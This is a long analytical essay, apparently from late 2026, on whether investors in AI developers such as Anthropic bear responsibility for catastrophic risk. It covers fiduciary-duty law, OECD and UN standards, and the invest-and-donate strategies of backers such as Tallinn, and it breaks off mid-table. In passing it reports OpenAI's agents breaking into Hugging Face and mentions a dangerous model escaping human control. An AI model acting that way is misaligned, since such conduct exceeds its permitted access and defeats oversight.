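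When Friedman wrote his essay, households owned about 80% of publicly traded US shares and institutions owned 16%. By 2017, according to Hart and Zingales, households owned 27% and institutions 60%. Managers who owe a fiduciary duty to someone else therefore now make most of shareholders' voting and buying decisions.

Fiduciary duty has two main parts, loyalty and prudence. Loyalty requires a pension trustee, for example, to act for the scheme's members and not use their money to help a friend, an employer or a political cause. Prudence requires the care and skill of a competent person in the same position, and normally some diversification. A trustee who put the whole fund into Anthropic after careful research and with the best intentions would be loyal but imprudent, because the fund would not be diversified.

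A trustee's duty then depends on what counts as the members' interests. If these are purely financial, the trustee can consider a catastrophe only as far as it affects returns. If members also have an interest in living in a safe world, or in not profiting from something they think is wrong, the trustee can consider those interests too.

The best-known English case on this question is *Cowan v Scargill*, decided in 1984. Arthur Scargill, the president of the National Union of Mineworkers, was a trustee of the miners' pension scheme. He and the other union-appointed trustees refused to approve an investment plan unless the scheme stopped increasing its overseas investments, withdrew its existing ones and avoided industries that competed with coal. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, ruled against them. He held that because the scheme existed to provide financial benefits, the trustees had to seek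 the best return for its present and future members, many of whom were retired and had little to gain from protecting the coal industry.

Megarry left an exception for ethical investment, although people often cite the case as a ban on it. He accepted that beneficiaries might want a non-financial benefit even if it reduced their income. His example was a trust whose beneficiaries were all adults with strict moral views, who might not consider larger returns from alcohol or weapons a benefit. He expected such cases to be rare, and a large pension scheme would seldom qualify because its members' moral views differ widely.

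According to *Revisiting Cowan v Scargill*, critics have argued that the decision has no proper basis in earlier law, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has suggested that it could be disregarded. In its 2014 report on fiduciary duties, the Commission proposed a test under which pension trustees may act on an ethical concern if they have good reason to think that members share it and doing so does not risk significant financial harm to the fund.

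Charities have more freedom, because they exist to serve a purpose and not to pay their members. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the High Court allowed two charities with environmental aims to exclude investments that conflicted with the Paris climate agreement, even if this reduced their returns. According to *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, the decision gave trustees broader discretion than lawyers had thought they had.

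The judge set out the rules in ten points, which the regulator, the Charity Commission, reprinted and endorsed in its *Update on investment guidance following Butler-Sloss case*. Trustees must use their investment powers to further the charity's purposes, normally by getting the best return at a suitable level of risk. But if they reasonably believe an investment might conflict with those purposes, they may exclude it after weighing how likely and how serious the conflict is against the likely financial cost. They may also consider whether the investment would drive away donors or damage the charity's reputation. The judge told them to be careful about excluding investments on "purely moral grounds", because supporters may legitimately disagree. Trustees who weigh all this properly have done their duty, even if a court would have decided differently.

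A charity that works to prevent AI disasters could therefore make a good case for not investing in AI developers, although it might also argue that owning shares helps its work. The case is less clear for a cancer charity. Human extinction caused by AI would defeat its purpose, but AI might also discover the cures it hopes for. The ten points do not limit "conflict" to the charity's own field, but trustees who relied on such a speculative conflict would need to show that they had considered both possibilities.

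### US pension law and the 2026 proposal

The main US law for private-sector pensions is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). OpenJurist's *29 USC 1104* gives the text, which requires a fiduciary to act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries" and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying reasonable expenses. In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that "benefits" here means financial benefits, such as retirement income, and the Department of Labor relied on that ruling in *Financial Factors in Selecting Plan Investments* (2020). Members' interest in not being killed by AI is therefore not a benefit in ERISA's sense.

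The law is less clear on how far a fiduciary may consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. Every version of the rules allows financial considerations. If a developer's weak security might lead to a ruinous lawsuit, a fiduciary can and should take that into account. The disagreement is about considerations unrelated to returns, and the Department of Labor has changed its position several times.

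Since 1994 the US Department of Labor has allowed some form of "tiebreaker", which lets a fiduciary use other considerations to choose between investments that are equally good financially. The Trump administration's 2020 rule kept the tiebreaker but required extra paperwork. The Biden administration's 2022 rule dropped the paperwork and named ESG factors as things that might affect risk and return. It also let fiduciaries consider plan members' preferences when choosing which funds to offer them, as long as every fund was a prudent choice.

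In November 2026 the department proposed to remove both the tiebreaker and the provision on members' preferences. According to Simpson Thacher's *DOL Proposes Rule To Remove References To ESG* (2026), the department thinks that fiduciaries could use the tiebreaker as a pretext. It also thinks that real ties may not exist, because a fiduciary can choose between two funds that look equal by picking the one with better customer service.

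Fiduciaries would also have to act with the exclusive purpose of "maximizing" members' financial benefits, according to the National Law Review's *DOL Proposes Changes to ERISA Investment Rules*. They would not have to chase high returns at the expense of prudence or diversification, and they could still consider ESG factors that affect risk and return. The standard would cover choosing investments, voting and other engagement with companies. K&L Gates' *DOL Takes Another Swing At ESG* (2026) notes that this goes further than the 2020 rule. Officials expect ESG funds to become a rare choice, according to Almazora's *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (2026). The 60-day public comment period runs until late January 2027, and the 2022 rule remains in force in the meantime.

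A Texas court had already taken a strict view of engagement. Bryan Spence, an American Airlines pilot, sued the company over its 401(k) plans, in which employees invest part of their pay for retirement. The plans held ordinary index funds run by BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. October Three's *Federal court finds American Airlines 401(k) plan ESG policies violate ERISA* explains that the dispute was over how BlackRock had voted the funds' shares and lobbied the companies' managers. In January 2025 the judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that American had been disloyal to the plans' members by letting BlackRock's ESG aims influence the plans. He did not find American imprudent, because it had followed normal industry practice in supervising the plans. He called this second finding a "shocking result", according to the Climate Litigation Database.

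The final judgment in *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc* (2025) awarded no damages, because Spence had not shown that the company's 401(k) plans lost money. But it permanently barred American from allowing votes or other engagement on the plans' behalf for non-financial ends that were not in members' best financial interest, and it required the company to appoint two independent members to the committee that oversees the plans. The order binds only American Airlines, and other courts can disagree, but Bloomberg Government's *American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits* (2025) describes it as a warning to other employers.

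Under this approach, whether a vote is lawful can depend on the reason for it. Suppose a fund manager votes for a shareholder proposal asking Alphabet to test its models more carefully. The vote is probably lawful if the manager's reason is that an accident would hurt Alphabet's long-term value, but it could breach the duty of loyalty if the reason is that an accident might kill a million people.

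Suppose four sets of trustees expect Anthropic's shares to do well but want to avoid them because they think the company endangers humanity. Whether their fiduciary duty allows this depends on whose money they manage.

| Trustees of | When they may avoid the shares on ethical grounds |
|---|---|
| A US company pension plan | Only if another investment serves the plan's financial interests equally well. Under the 2026 proposal, never. |
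| An English pension scheme | On the Law Commission's test, if they have good reason to think members agree and the fund does not risk significant financial harm. |
| An English charity | If they reasonably think the shares may conflict with its purposes, and the conflict outweighs the financial cost. |
| A US charity | If the decision is prudent. The law in nearly every state lets them consider the charity's purposes, as Hart and Zingales note. |

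ERISA does not cover US state pension funds, mutual funds or university endowments, though Hart and Zingales say these tend to follow its rules. An English or US pension trustee who holds a broad index fund needs no ethical argument to keep it, because that is an ordinary way to diversify.

### Universal owners and the limits of diversification

Some people think that fiduciary duty, properly understood, already requires large funds to care about catastrophes. Their argument is about universal owners, investors so widely diversified that when one of their companies does harm, their other holdings lose value. Such an investor should care about the value of the whole market rather than that of any single company.

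Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every listed company in the world, which together are worth $100 trillion. A developer can add $200 billion to its own value by skipping some safety tests, which would make the fund $2 billion richer. But skipping the tests also creates a 1% chance of an AI-assisted attack on banks and power grids that would wipe $40 trillion off the value of other companies. The expected loss is $400 billion, of which the fund's share is $4 billion. The fund should therefore want the developer to run the tests, for purely financial reasons. A founder who owns 1% of the developer and nothing else would prefer to skip them.

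In theory, a pension trustee could use this argument even under the proposed US rule, because the aim is to protect members' savings. Whittaker similarly told Semafor that social instability is "bad for investors" once it disrupts the system itself. But a court might suspect that the calculation was a pretext, and the trustee would have trouble defending the numbers.

The universal owner will not always want caution either. If skipping the tests also brought forward $1 trillion of profits at other companies, the fund would gain another $10 billion and should support skipping them. Hart and Zingales mention a different drawback, that managers who try to maximise the combined value of many companies may discourage them from competing with each other.

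Extinction fits the argument badly, because a fund cannot escape it by moving money from Anthropic into government bonds or farmland.

Our $1 trillion fund might still have a financial reason to use its votes to make extinction less likely. If those votes reduced the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, the expected value of the fund's assets would rise by about $100 million. On this view, extinction is a financial risk that no investor can diversify away.

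But when the trustees calculate the harm from a catastrophe, they count only the members' savings, which average $100,000 each. If the fund has 10 million members, the same votes would save 1,000 of their lives in expectation, and 800,000 lives worldwide.

Even the $100 million is doubtful. A traditional pension scheme promises an income for life, so it owes less when members die early. If everyone died, it would owe nothing and could count as fully funded, which suggests that pension accounting is the wrong tool for this question.

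Some measures would help against both kinds of disaster. Better security at a developer might stop attackers from stealing a model to use against banks, and might also keep a dangerous model from escaping human control. Universal owners can demand such measures for financial reasons and make extinction less likely as a side effect. They have much less financial reason to support costly precautions, such as a long pause, whose main benefit would be to prevent extinction.

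### What the law permits and what morality permits

The law therefore lets many trustees ignore people outside their fund who might die, except as far as those deaths would affect returns, and sometimes it requires them to. Few moral views would allow someone to disregard strangers' lives so completely.

Defenders of the market view can reply that professionals often serve only one side. A defence lawyer works for the client and leaves the public's interests to the prosecutor and the judge. This is acceptable because others have the job of protecting the public, and it would be much harder to defend in a court with no prosecutor. Similarly, trustees' narrow loyalty is easiest to justify where governments regulate AI well, and harder the further the law lags behind.

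A promise to one person also cannot cancel a duty to another. If I agree to manage my neighbour's savings, I may not poison a river to increase them, even if the law does not yet forbid it. Buying shares in a company that might do harm is very different from poisoning a river, but how different is a question about complicity, which my duty to my neighbour does not settle.

A trustee who believes that a developer is dangerous, but is legally forbidden to sell for that reason, still has a real excuse. Blame requires some control, and the legal restriction removes much of it. The trustee can make the financial case for caution, tell members about the problem, press for a change in the law or, in an extreme case, resign. Some of the responsibility also passes to the legislators and officials who wrote the rules.

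Venture firms have less of an excuse. They owe duties to the people whose money they manage, but they negotiate the terms before accepting the money. A firm that did not want to back AI developers could say so at the start and raise money from people who agreed.

People who invest their own money cannot use fiduciary duty as an excuse. Friedman objected to spending other people's money on social purposes. He wrote that a business owner who gives up profit for a social purpose is "spending his own money" and has every right to do so. Even an executive, he added, may as a private person refuse to work for particular companies for reasons of conscience. He held that social responsibilities belong to individuals. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, had such responsibilities if he was investing his own fortune. A nurse who owns ten shares has them too, since she has no duty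 to beneficiaries and can sell whenever the Nasdaq is open.

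## The case that responsibility depends on involvement and leverage

A third view is that investors' duties grow with their involvement in a harm and their leverage over the company. Amazon and a saver with ten shares both own part of Anthropic, but few people would hold them equally responsible for what it does. People who hold this view reject Friedman's claim that obeying the law and ethical custom is enough, but they don't think every purchase of shares endangers strangers.

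Two international standards set out this view in the most detail. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed, apply to businesses of every size. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has similar rules for multinational companies, and its *Responsible business conduct for institutional investors* (2017) explains what they mean for pension funds and asset managers. Neither standard is legally binding. Both cover businesses rather than individual shareholders, though an individual could apply the same reasoning.

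The UN principles and their official commentary, reprinted by the nonprofit Shift, require businesses to respect human rights even where the law does not and governments fail to do their own part. Doing good elsewhere does not offset a failure to respect those rights. Under that rule, an investor could not excuse the harm a developer does by pointing to diseases its models might cure, though someone who simply counts lives saved and lost could.

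### Causing, contributing and being linked

Both standards sort businesses by their relation to a harm.

| Relation | What it means | What the business should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its own acts or failures to act lead directly to the harm. | Stop, and remedy any harm already done. |
| Contributing | It substantially helps or encourages someone else to cause the harm. Trivial contributions do not count. | Stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce what harm remains, and help to remedy the rest. |
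| Directly linked | It has neither caused nor contributed to the harm, but a business relationship connects the harm to its operations, products or services. | Use its leverage to get the other party to prevent or reduce the harm. It need not provide the remedy. |

If a criminal group used a badly safeguarded model to make a biological weapon, the criminals would cause the resulting deaths and the developer would arguably contribute to them. The developer's shareholders would normally be only linked to the deaths, through their shareholding, which the OECD counts as a business relationship even when it is small.

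The OECD says this link does not shift the developer's responsibility onto its investors. Investors are responsible for their own conduct, including how they use their leverage. An investor that is only linked to a harm therefore has a duty to act from now on but is not necessarily to blame, while one that contributes to the harm is much closer to complicity.

An investor can use leverage by talking to directors, voting, joining forces with other shareholders or pressing governments for better rules. If nothing works, the OECD's advice depends partly on whether the relationship is "crucial", meaning that it provides something essential that the investor cannot reasonably get elsewhere:

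- An investor with leverage in a company that is not crucial should try to reduce the harm and, if that fails, take steps to leave.
- An investor without leverage in such a company should look for reasonable ways to gain some, and consider leaving if it cannot.
- An investor in a crucial company may stay after failing to change it, but should show what it has tried and accept the possible consequences of staying.

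Investors should also ask whether divesting would do harm, for instance by removing the only shareholder pressing for caution. The OECD treats divestment as a last resort in most cases. For the worst harms it can be the first response, and many investors refuse from the start to hold companies that make cluster munitions or biological weapons.

The OECD gives two examples of investor pressure that seems to have worked. The oil company Soco agreed to stop exploring in Virunga National Park in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after intensive lobbying by its investors. The drug company Mylan improved its conduct after critics objected to the use of one of its products for executions in US prisons. A Dutch government body concluded that investors had probably helped, some by talking to Mylan and others by divesting. In both cases, the investors could name one particular thing they wanted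 the company to stop.

### A founding backer, a cloud company and an index fund

A founding backer such as Jaan Tallinn seems to have contributed substantially to what the company does later, at least if it could not have started without the money. But the OECD mostly reserves "contributing" for investors who have real managerial control or who push managers towards something harmful. On that reading, a backer who supplied the money and left every decision to the founders would only be "linked" to what the company does. The standards also offer little guidance to someone whose contribution is already complete and can't be undone by selling their shares.

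Amazon holds a minority stake in Anthropic, so as a shareholder it is probably only linked to harm done by Claude. But it also sells Anthropic computing power. Suppose Anthropic wanted to delay a model for further tests, and Amazon threatened to raise its prices unless the model came out on time. If the model then did serious damage, Amazon would have encouraged the harm and would owe the victims a share of the remedy.

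Amazon's responsibility would be less clear if it had only run the servers. The model might not have existed without them, but Amazon rents similar servers to thousands of ordinary businesses. In either case, Amazon has more leverage than almost any other investor because it could make safety testing a condition of supply. But it has a financial reason not to, since it earns more when Anthropic trains and runs more models. Other investors also have mixed interests. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC among the buyers in the $26 billion private placement, and all of them make or sell equipment or computing power that AI companies need.

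In nearly every case, an index fund is only linked to Anthropic's harms. Its manager should still raise concerns with the company, alone or with other investors. If a harm is severe and the company will not change, the manager should consider whether it is practical to switch to a tailored index that excludes the company. The pension fund that hired the manager should check that the manager does this. Small shareholders also have a responsibility to act. BSR, which advises companies on sustainability, writes in *What the OECD Guidelines Mean for Investors* that a lack of leverage "is no excuse to do nothing".

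### What investors in AI have been asked to do

So far, people applying these standards to technology have focused on harms more familiar than catastrophe. The Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-supported investor network, encouraged its members to use the OECD's guidance, IPE reported. Its summary covered using leverage, tracking results and enabling remedy, all of which could apply to any industry.

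B-Tech, the UN human rights office's technology programme, produced a guide to help investors judge whether a technology company's business model threatens human rights (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *UN B-Tech project launches Institutional Investor Business Model Tool*, 2023). In an earlier briefing, reprinted by the Resource Centre, B-Tech told investors that they are responsible at every stage of a company's life, from start-up to maturity. That would include venture firms that back a developer before it has a product.

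B-Tech is now preparing further guidance for AI investors with the Project Liberty Institute. According to Project Liberty's announcement, the guidance is mainly meant to help investors spot companies whose business models threaten people's control over their own data. Swissnex's *Beyond Algorithms and Capital* reports that the partners have held consultations in New York, São Paulo, Seoul and Tokyo. All this work offers an investor worried about extinction a method, but little advice on what to ask of a developer.

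Some investors have pooled their leverage. Hill's *Urging Responsible AI Practices to Safeguard Trust and Mitigate Risks* describes a coalition of 32 financial institutions that urged technology companies to commit to ethical AI. The institutions together managed $6.9 trillion, about four times Anthropic's market value.

### Index funds and involuntary ownership

Nasdaq lets large new companies into the Nasdaq-100 after only 15 trading days, and has confirmed that Anthropic will join on December 21. A JPMorgan analyst expects this to generate more than $12 billion of demand for the shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026). Index funds will buy the shares because Anthropic is in the index, without anyone at the funds having to decide whether it deserves the money.

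Managers of such funds often say that they have no choice. In *Index investors can't shirk responsibility on big tech, AI and human rights*, Pachoud and Grova, who have both advised UN experts on business and human rights, argue that this defence fails. They report that fund managers increasingly rely on the OECD's remarks about crucial relationships to claim that the largest technology companies are too important to a diversified portfolio for anyone to sell.

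Pachoud and Grova make two main replies. First, the idea of a crucial relationship was meant for cases like a factory that depends on a single supplier for an essential part, and even there it changes only the order in which the factory should try its options. Second, the fund's mandate was written by people, and trustees can change it by choosing a different index, adjusting the weights or excluding an industry. If pressure on a company fails and the harm continues, trustees should reconsider the mandate itself.

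Their example is Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the largest in the world. Its Ethics Council was preparing to examine the fund's big technology holdings. The finance minister objected that selling shares in companies of that size would undermine the fund's index-tracking model and threaten its returns. The existing rules for excluding companies were then suspended. The ministry maintains that the fund's mandate still follows the UN and OECD standards.

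The OECD's text only partly supports Pachoud and Grova. The OECD says a single company is unlikely to be crucial, though a whole category of large companies might be. But it allows an investor to keep its stake in a crucial company after the investor's efforts have failed, provided the investor shows what it tried and accepts the consequences. Pachoud and Grova go further, writing that an investor who cannot leave has a greater responsibility to use its leverage.

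Leaving also gets harder as a fund excludes more companies. Excluding only Anthropic would be fairly easy, but the fund would still own shares in Alphabet and Amazon, which hold large stakes in Anthropic. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together make up about 27% of the Nasdaq-100, according to the index weights in Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026). A fund that avoided all four would barely track the index, and its trustees might struggle to justify the decision under their fiduciary duty.

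Many savers who own shares through an index have no choice about it. The trustees who pick the index have much more choice, and the companies that write its rules have more still. The OECD states that its recommendations also apply to these companies and to the banks that run share offerings, but its guidance for investors does not set out what either should do.

### What public officials asked for in 2026

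On October 15, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to pause its IPO. Levine, an elected Democrat, oversees pension funds for more than 750,000 people, including teachers, police officers and firefighters. Daily Sabah reported that the funds held $330 billion at the end of August, including about $7 million in Anthropic, or about $2 of every $100,000.

The holding came through private equity funds, according to CNA. But the city also tracks the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, so the pension funds would buy more as soon as Anthropic joined it. For example, a fund with $50 billion in an index where Anthropic makes up 0.5% would own $250 million of the company's shares. Levine's office said the funds would "automatically become long-term investors".

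Levine wanted Anthropic to address its concerns about safety, governance and the pace of AI development before it sold shares to the public. Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA* (2026) reports that he cited the prospectus's warning of existential risks and Dario Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down. He argued that a company that wanted caution about the pace of AI should be equally cautious about the timing of its IPO.

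He also thought that a safety agreement several developers had signed with the Trump administration a month earlier was not enough, according to Teleborsa's *Anthropic dialoga con Comptroller di New York dopo la lettera* (2026). In an interview, he argued for waiting because a catastrophic accident after the IPO would be disastrous for the share price. Pension law clearly lets trustees act on financial reasons like this.

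Anthropic opened talks with Levine within days but still went public five weeks after the letter, at a price above its initial range. The press releases in the NYC Comptroller's *Newsroom* (2026) up to December 1 announce no agreement between them. Mint reports that Anthropic will join the Russell 1000, which covers the largest companies in the Russell 3000, on December 14, so the purchases Levine's office predicted are close.

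Levine did much of what an investor with little leverage should do under the standards. He publicly made a specific request before the sale, when Anthropic still wanted something from investors. But he could not credibly threaten to skip the sale, because the city's index funds would eventually have to buy the shares and plenty of other investors wanted them.

It is also unclear how much a pause would have achieved. Anthropic had enough cash to keep training models for some time without an IPO. And safety, governance and the pace of AI are so broad that nobody could easily say when the company had "fully" addressed them. Soco's investors had a much clearer test, since they could see whether the company was still exploring in the park.

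On May 12, the attorneys general of ten states, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, sent a letter asking the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share offerings, to examine OpenAI's filings with special care. Their main concern was that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had personal investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. They wanted full disclosure of such conflicts, and warned that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" once OpenAI joined stock indexes, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026).

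Disclosure only partly addresses the attorneys general's complaint. They wrote that it would help the states' investment funds decide whether to buy OpenAI's shares, but a fund that is forced to buy them has no such decision to make. Disclosure could still help these funds by lowering an inflated price, or by giving them grounds to sue if OpenAI hid something. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* shows that the letter was meant to protect retired public employees and other investors. The letter was not about people whom OpenAI's models might harm.

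Other officials soon took up that subject. PBS News reported that Florida, one of the ten states, sued OpenAI in June after two shootings. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) reported that New York had demanded records about advertising, minors and users' data, days after OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO. Eight states sued in October, accusing OpenAI of concealing risks and using inadequate safeguards. There is no sign that the May letter led to any of this. OpenAI has not yet gone public, so nobody has been forced to buy its shares.

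SpaceX received similar letters about shareholders' rights. In May, Levine and the heads of two other large pension funds, with more than $1 trillion between them, objected to the control its management would keep after its IPO (NYC Comptroller, 2026). Thirteen state financial officers raised the same problem in a letter on June 11, according to the Comptroller of Maryland's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026). SpaceX went public that month and joined the Nasdaq-100 in July.

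Six of the state financial officers who wrote to Anthropic in November 2026 had explained their reasoning a year earlier in *State Officials' Letter to Asset Managers* (Cohen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), addressed to the head of BlackRock. The letter argued that the 100 largest companies make up more than 70% of the US stock market, so large pension funds cannot realistically avoid these companies and must be free to press them to change. It was a response to another group of state officials, who wanted asset managers to put less pressure on companies.

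Levine and the signatories of the 2025 letter agree with the attorneys general, all of them Republicans, that pension funds cannot avoid owning shares in the largest companies, but they disagree about what the funds need in return. The attorneys general asked for honest accounts of the company, while Levine and the signatories want a say in how it behaves.

### Where the standards fit AI badly

Both standards were written with harms like forced labour or a polluted river in mind. A business can usually identify the victims of such harms, ask them what they need and compensate them. A business that helped cause human extinction could do none of these things, so the duty to remedy, which is the main practical difference between contributing to a harm and being linked to it, would have no effect.

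But the standards do cover harms that have not yet happened, and under them investors should begin with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Extinction would be the most severe harm possible on all three measures. An investor who followed the standards would therefore have good reason to put AI developers near the top of their priorities, above many companies with worse records so far.

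It is harder to say what such an investor should do next. The OECD's steps for staying invested or divesting apply to a company that is already causing or contributing to harm, and they depend on the investor being able to tell when the risk has fallen. With an AI developer, experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and which practices make it more likely.

The rule against offsetting is also open to objection. Suppose a careful developer adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, but takes customers from a reckless rival that would otherwise have added three. Someone who cares only about the total risk should welcome the careful developer, but under a strict reading of the UN commentary, that developer could not use the rival's recklessness as an excuse. The standards let investors consider what would happen if they left, which partly meets this objection.

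Tying duties to leverage may also reward investors for avoiding it. Suppose two funds each put $1 billion into the same developer. One takes a board seat, and the other stays silent. The first fund's director persuades the developer to publish a model for outside researchers to study, and criminals use the model in an attack. The first fund may have contributed to the harm and may owe the victims a remedy, while the second is only linked to it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise every investor to stay silent.

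This result is partly fair, because people who help steer a company should answer for what it does. The OECD still gives the silent fund some responsibility, since even an investor with no leverage must investigate the risks and look for reasonable ways to gain influence. It would be better to judge investors by the leverage they could reasonably get than by what they already have. The New York funds' $7 million of Anthropic shares gave them very little influence over the company, but Levine had shown in the SpaceX letter that he could find allies with far more money.

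Even then, the standards mostly call for effort, which is easy to fake. A pension fund that regarded Anthropic as crucial could write to the company's directors every year, publish the letters and keep the shares for decades without changing anything. Pachoud and Grova reject such endless engagement, but they do not say how long an investor should keep trying. According to the OECD, the more severe the harm, the sooner the investor should see an improvement. That suggests a short deadline for a developer that might cause a catastrophe, but investors would first have to agree on what counts as an improvement.

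## The case for investing in order to fund or encourage safety

Some of the people most worried about AI have invested in it because they think an investor can make it less dangerous, either by backing a developer that takes more care than its rivals or by spending the profits on safety work. Nick Bostrom adds that the world may handle advanced AI better if many more people own a part of it.

### Backing the more careful developer

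In 2024 three American philanthropies, the Ford Foundation, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Omidyar Network, bought shares in Anthropic. The leaders of Ford and Omidyar Network explained the purchase in an article for Observer. They worried about biased models, disinformation, displaced workers and the dominance of the largest technology companies, and did not mention extinction.

They chose Anthropic partly because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. They also liked its method of training Claude to follow written principles, some of which came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

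The argument for investing in a careful developer works only if somebody is going to build advanced AI anyway, some developers are more careful than others, and outsiders can tell which. The careful developer must also take business from reckless ones. If a developer that adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction enters the market without taking business from a rival that adds three, the total added risk rises from three points to about four, or more if competition makes them hurry.

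Jaan Tallinn saw this problem when he led Anthropic's first funding round. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said it was great to have a company focused on safety, but added that "this is proliferation".

The foundations' stake was too small to affect how fast Anthropic grew. ImpactAlpha's *In a dangerous world, impact investors look for the alpha* puts it at $5 million, while Amazon and Google had by then invested a combined $6 billion. The purchase made more sense as a way to be heard by the company and to show other investors what responsible investment in AI might look like. Chris Jurgens of Omidyar Network has described its engagement with Anthropic as productive, though ImpactAlpha reported no specific changes the foundations had brought about.

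The foundations' choice was tested in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network told ImpactAlpha that the refusal was "our investment thesis in action". Rey Ramsey of the Nathan Cummings Foundation also supported the company, while ImpactAlpha quoted nobody from Ford.

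The refusal is decent evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for a principle. It did less to restrain the military, which soon reached an agreement with OpenAI instead. Days before the Pentagon's final deadline, Anthropic had relaxed its own rules on how safe a model must be before release, explaining that government policy now favoured competitiveness. Ramsey answered that all AI companies face complicated choices, which may be true but could be used to excuse almost anything. Neither the 2024 article nor the 2026 statements named anything Anthropic could do that would make the foundations sell.

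### Investing and giving the gains away

Tallinn originally hoped to influence developers from within. He put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups and told Semafor in 2023 that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". By then he thought this plan had failed. Neither Anthropic nor the other developers he had funded signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, calling for a six-month pause in AI development. (Anthropic said it never signs petitions.) He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious developer, but was not sure that anyone should be doing such work.

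He has since described his policy, in an online discussion, as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He gave three reasons:

- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks venture firms would have funded Anthropic from the start if he had not.
- He gives away more when he is richer.
- The world needs his philanthropy more if AI progresses quickly, which is also when AI companies are likely to be worth the most.

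The first reason fits badly with the argument for backing a careful developer, because an investor cannot fully claim both that the money was replaceable and that it helped bring Anthropic into existence. If venture firms would have supplied the same money, Tallinn did little harm by investing, but he also did little to help a careful company get started, and mainly changed who received the profit. In ERR News' *WSJ*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal profile, his friends and colleagues describe his view in much the same way, saying that someone less concerned about safety might have taken his place.

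Forbes estimated that Tallinn invested about $60 million in Anthropic and that his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the IPO price, or 260 times as much, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. If he had given the $60 million to safety groups instead, each dollar would have needed to do 260 times as much good as a dollar he gives now to match what he could do with the stake. Early grants to a small field may have done several times as much good as later ones, but 260 times as much seems unlikely.

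That comparison benefits from hindsight, since most start-ups return far less and many return nothing. According to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, people familiar with the investment told CNBC that Tallinn did not expect Anthropic to be profitable. If so, the prospect of billions for safety work can hardly have been his main reason for investing in 2021, though it is a good reason to be glad today that he did.

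Most of the promised benefit also lies in the future. ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel* reports that Tallinn has given about $170 million to AI safety, according to his own list of donations. His Anthropic stake is worth about 90 times that. He cannot sell it yet because early shareholders agreed not to sell for some months after the IPO. He had announced no plan for the money when CzechCrunch wrote about him in November.

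Tallinn has conceded several points to his critics. Before the IPO, he admitted that shares in private companies are hard to sell and that his policy "does not work too well" if transformative AI arrives very soon. Asked whether the safety efforts he supported had made up for the extra competition that Anthropic created, he agreed that he did not know, and said that the people who recommend grants for him are often similarly unsure whether a project helps or harms. He also grants that the policy is easier to criticise when judged as a rule for everyone in his position. But a world in which he had declined to invest does not seem obviously better to him.

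Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined the same funding round in 2021. In early 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake, then worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes that this would let them put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* also reported the transfer. The couple gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 but own no stake in the company.

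Their giving offers some evidence of what safety funding can achieve. They are the main funders of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the incident. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). But most of Coefficient's money came from Facebook shares, so Redwood is better evidence for philanthropy than for investing in AI developers.

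### Mission hedging

Tallinn's third reason is an example of mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value when one's charitable money is most needed. For instance, a charity that helps flood victims might hold shares in a pump manufacturer, because the shares should rise when floods are common.

An invented example shows how this could work for AI safety. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI progress is fast. AI shares return 3 times the stake if progress is fast and half the stake if it is slow. A fund that follows the whole stock market returns 1.25 times the stake either way. A donated dollar does 3 units of good if progress is fast, because the danger is greater then, and 1 unit if it is slow.

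For each dollar invested, the results are:

| Investment | Value if progress is fast | Value if progress is slow | Expected money | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $3.00 | $0.50 | $1.25 | 3.05 |
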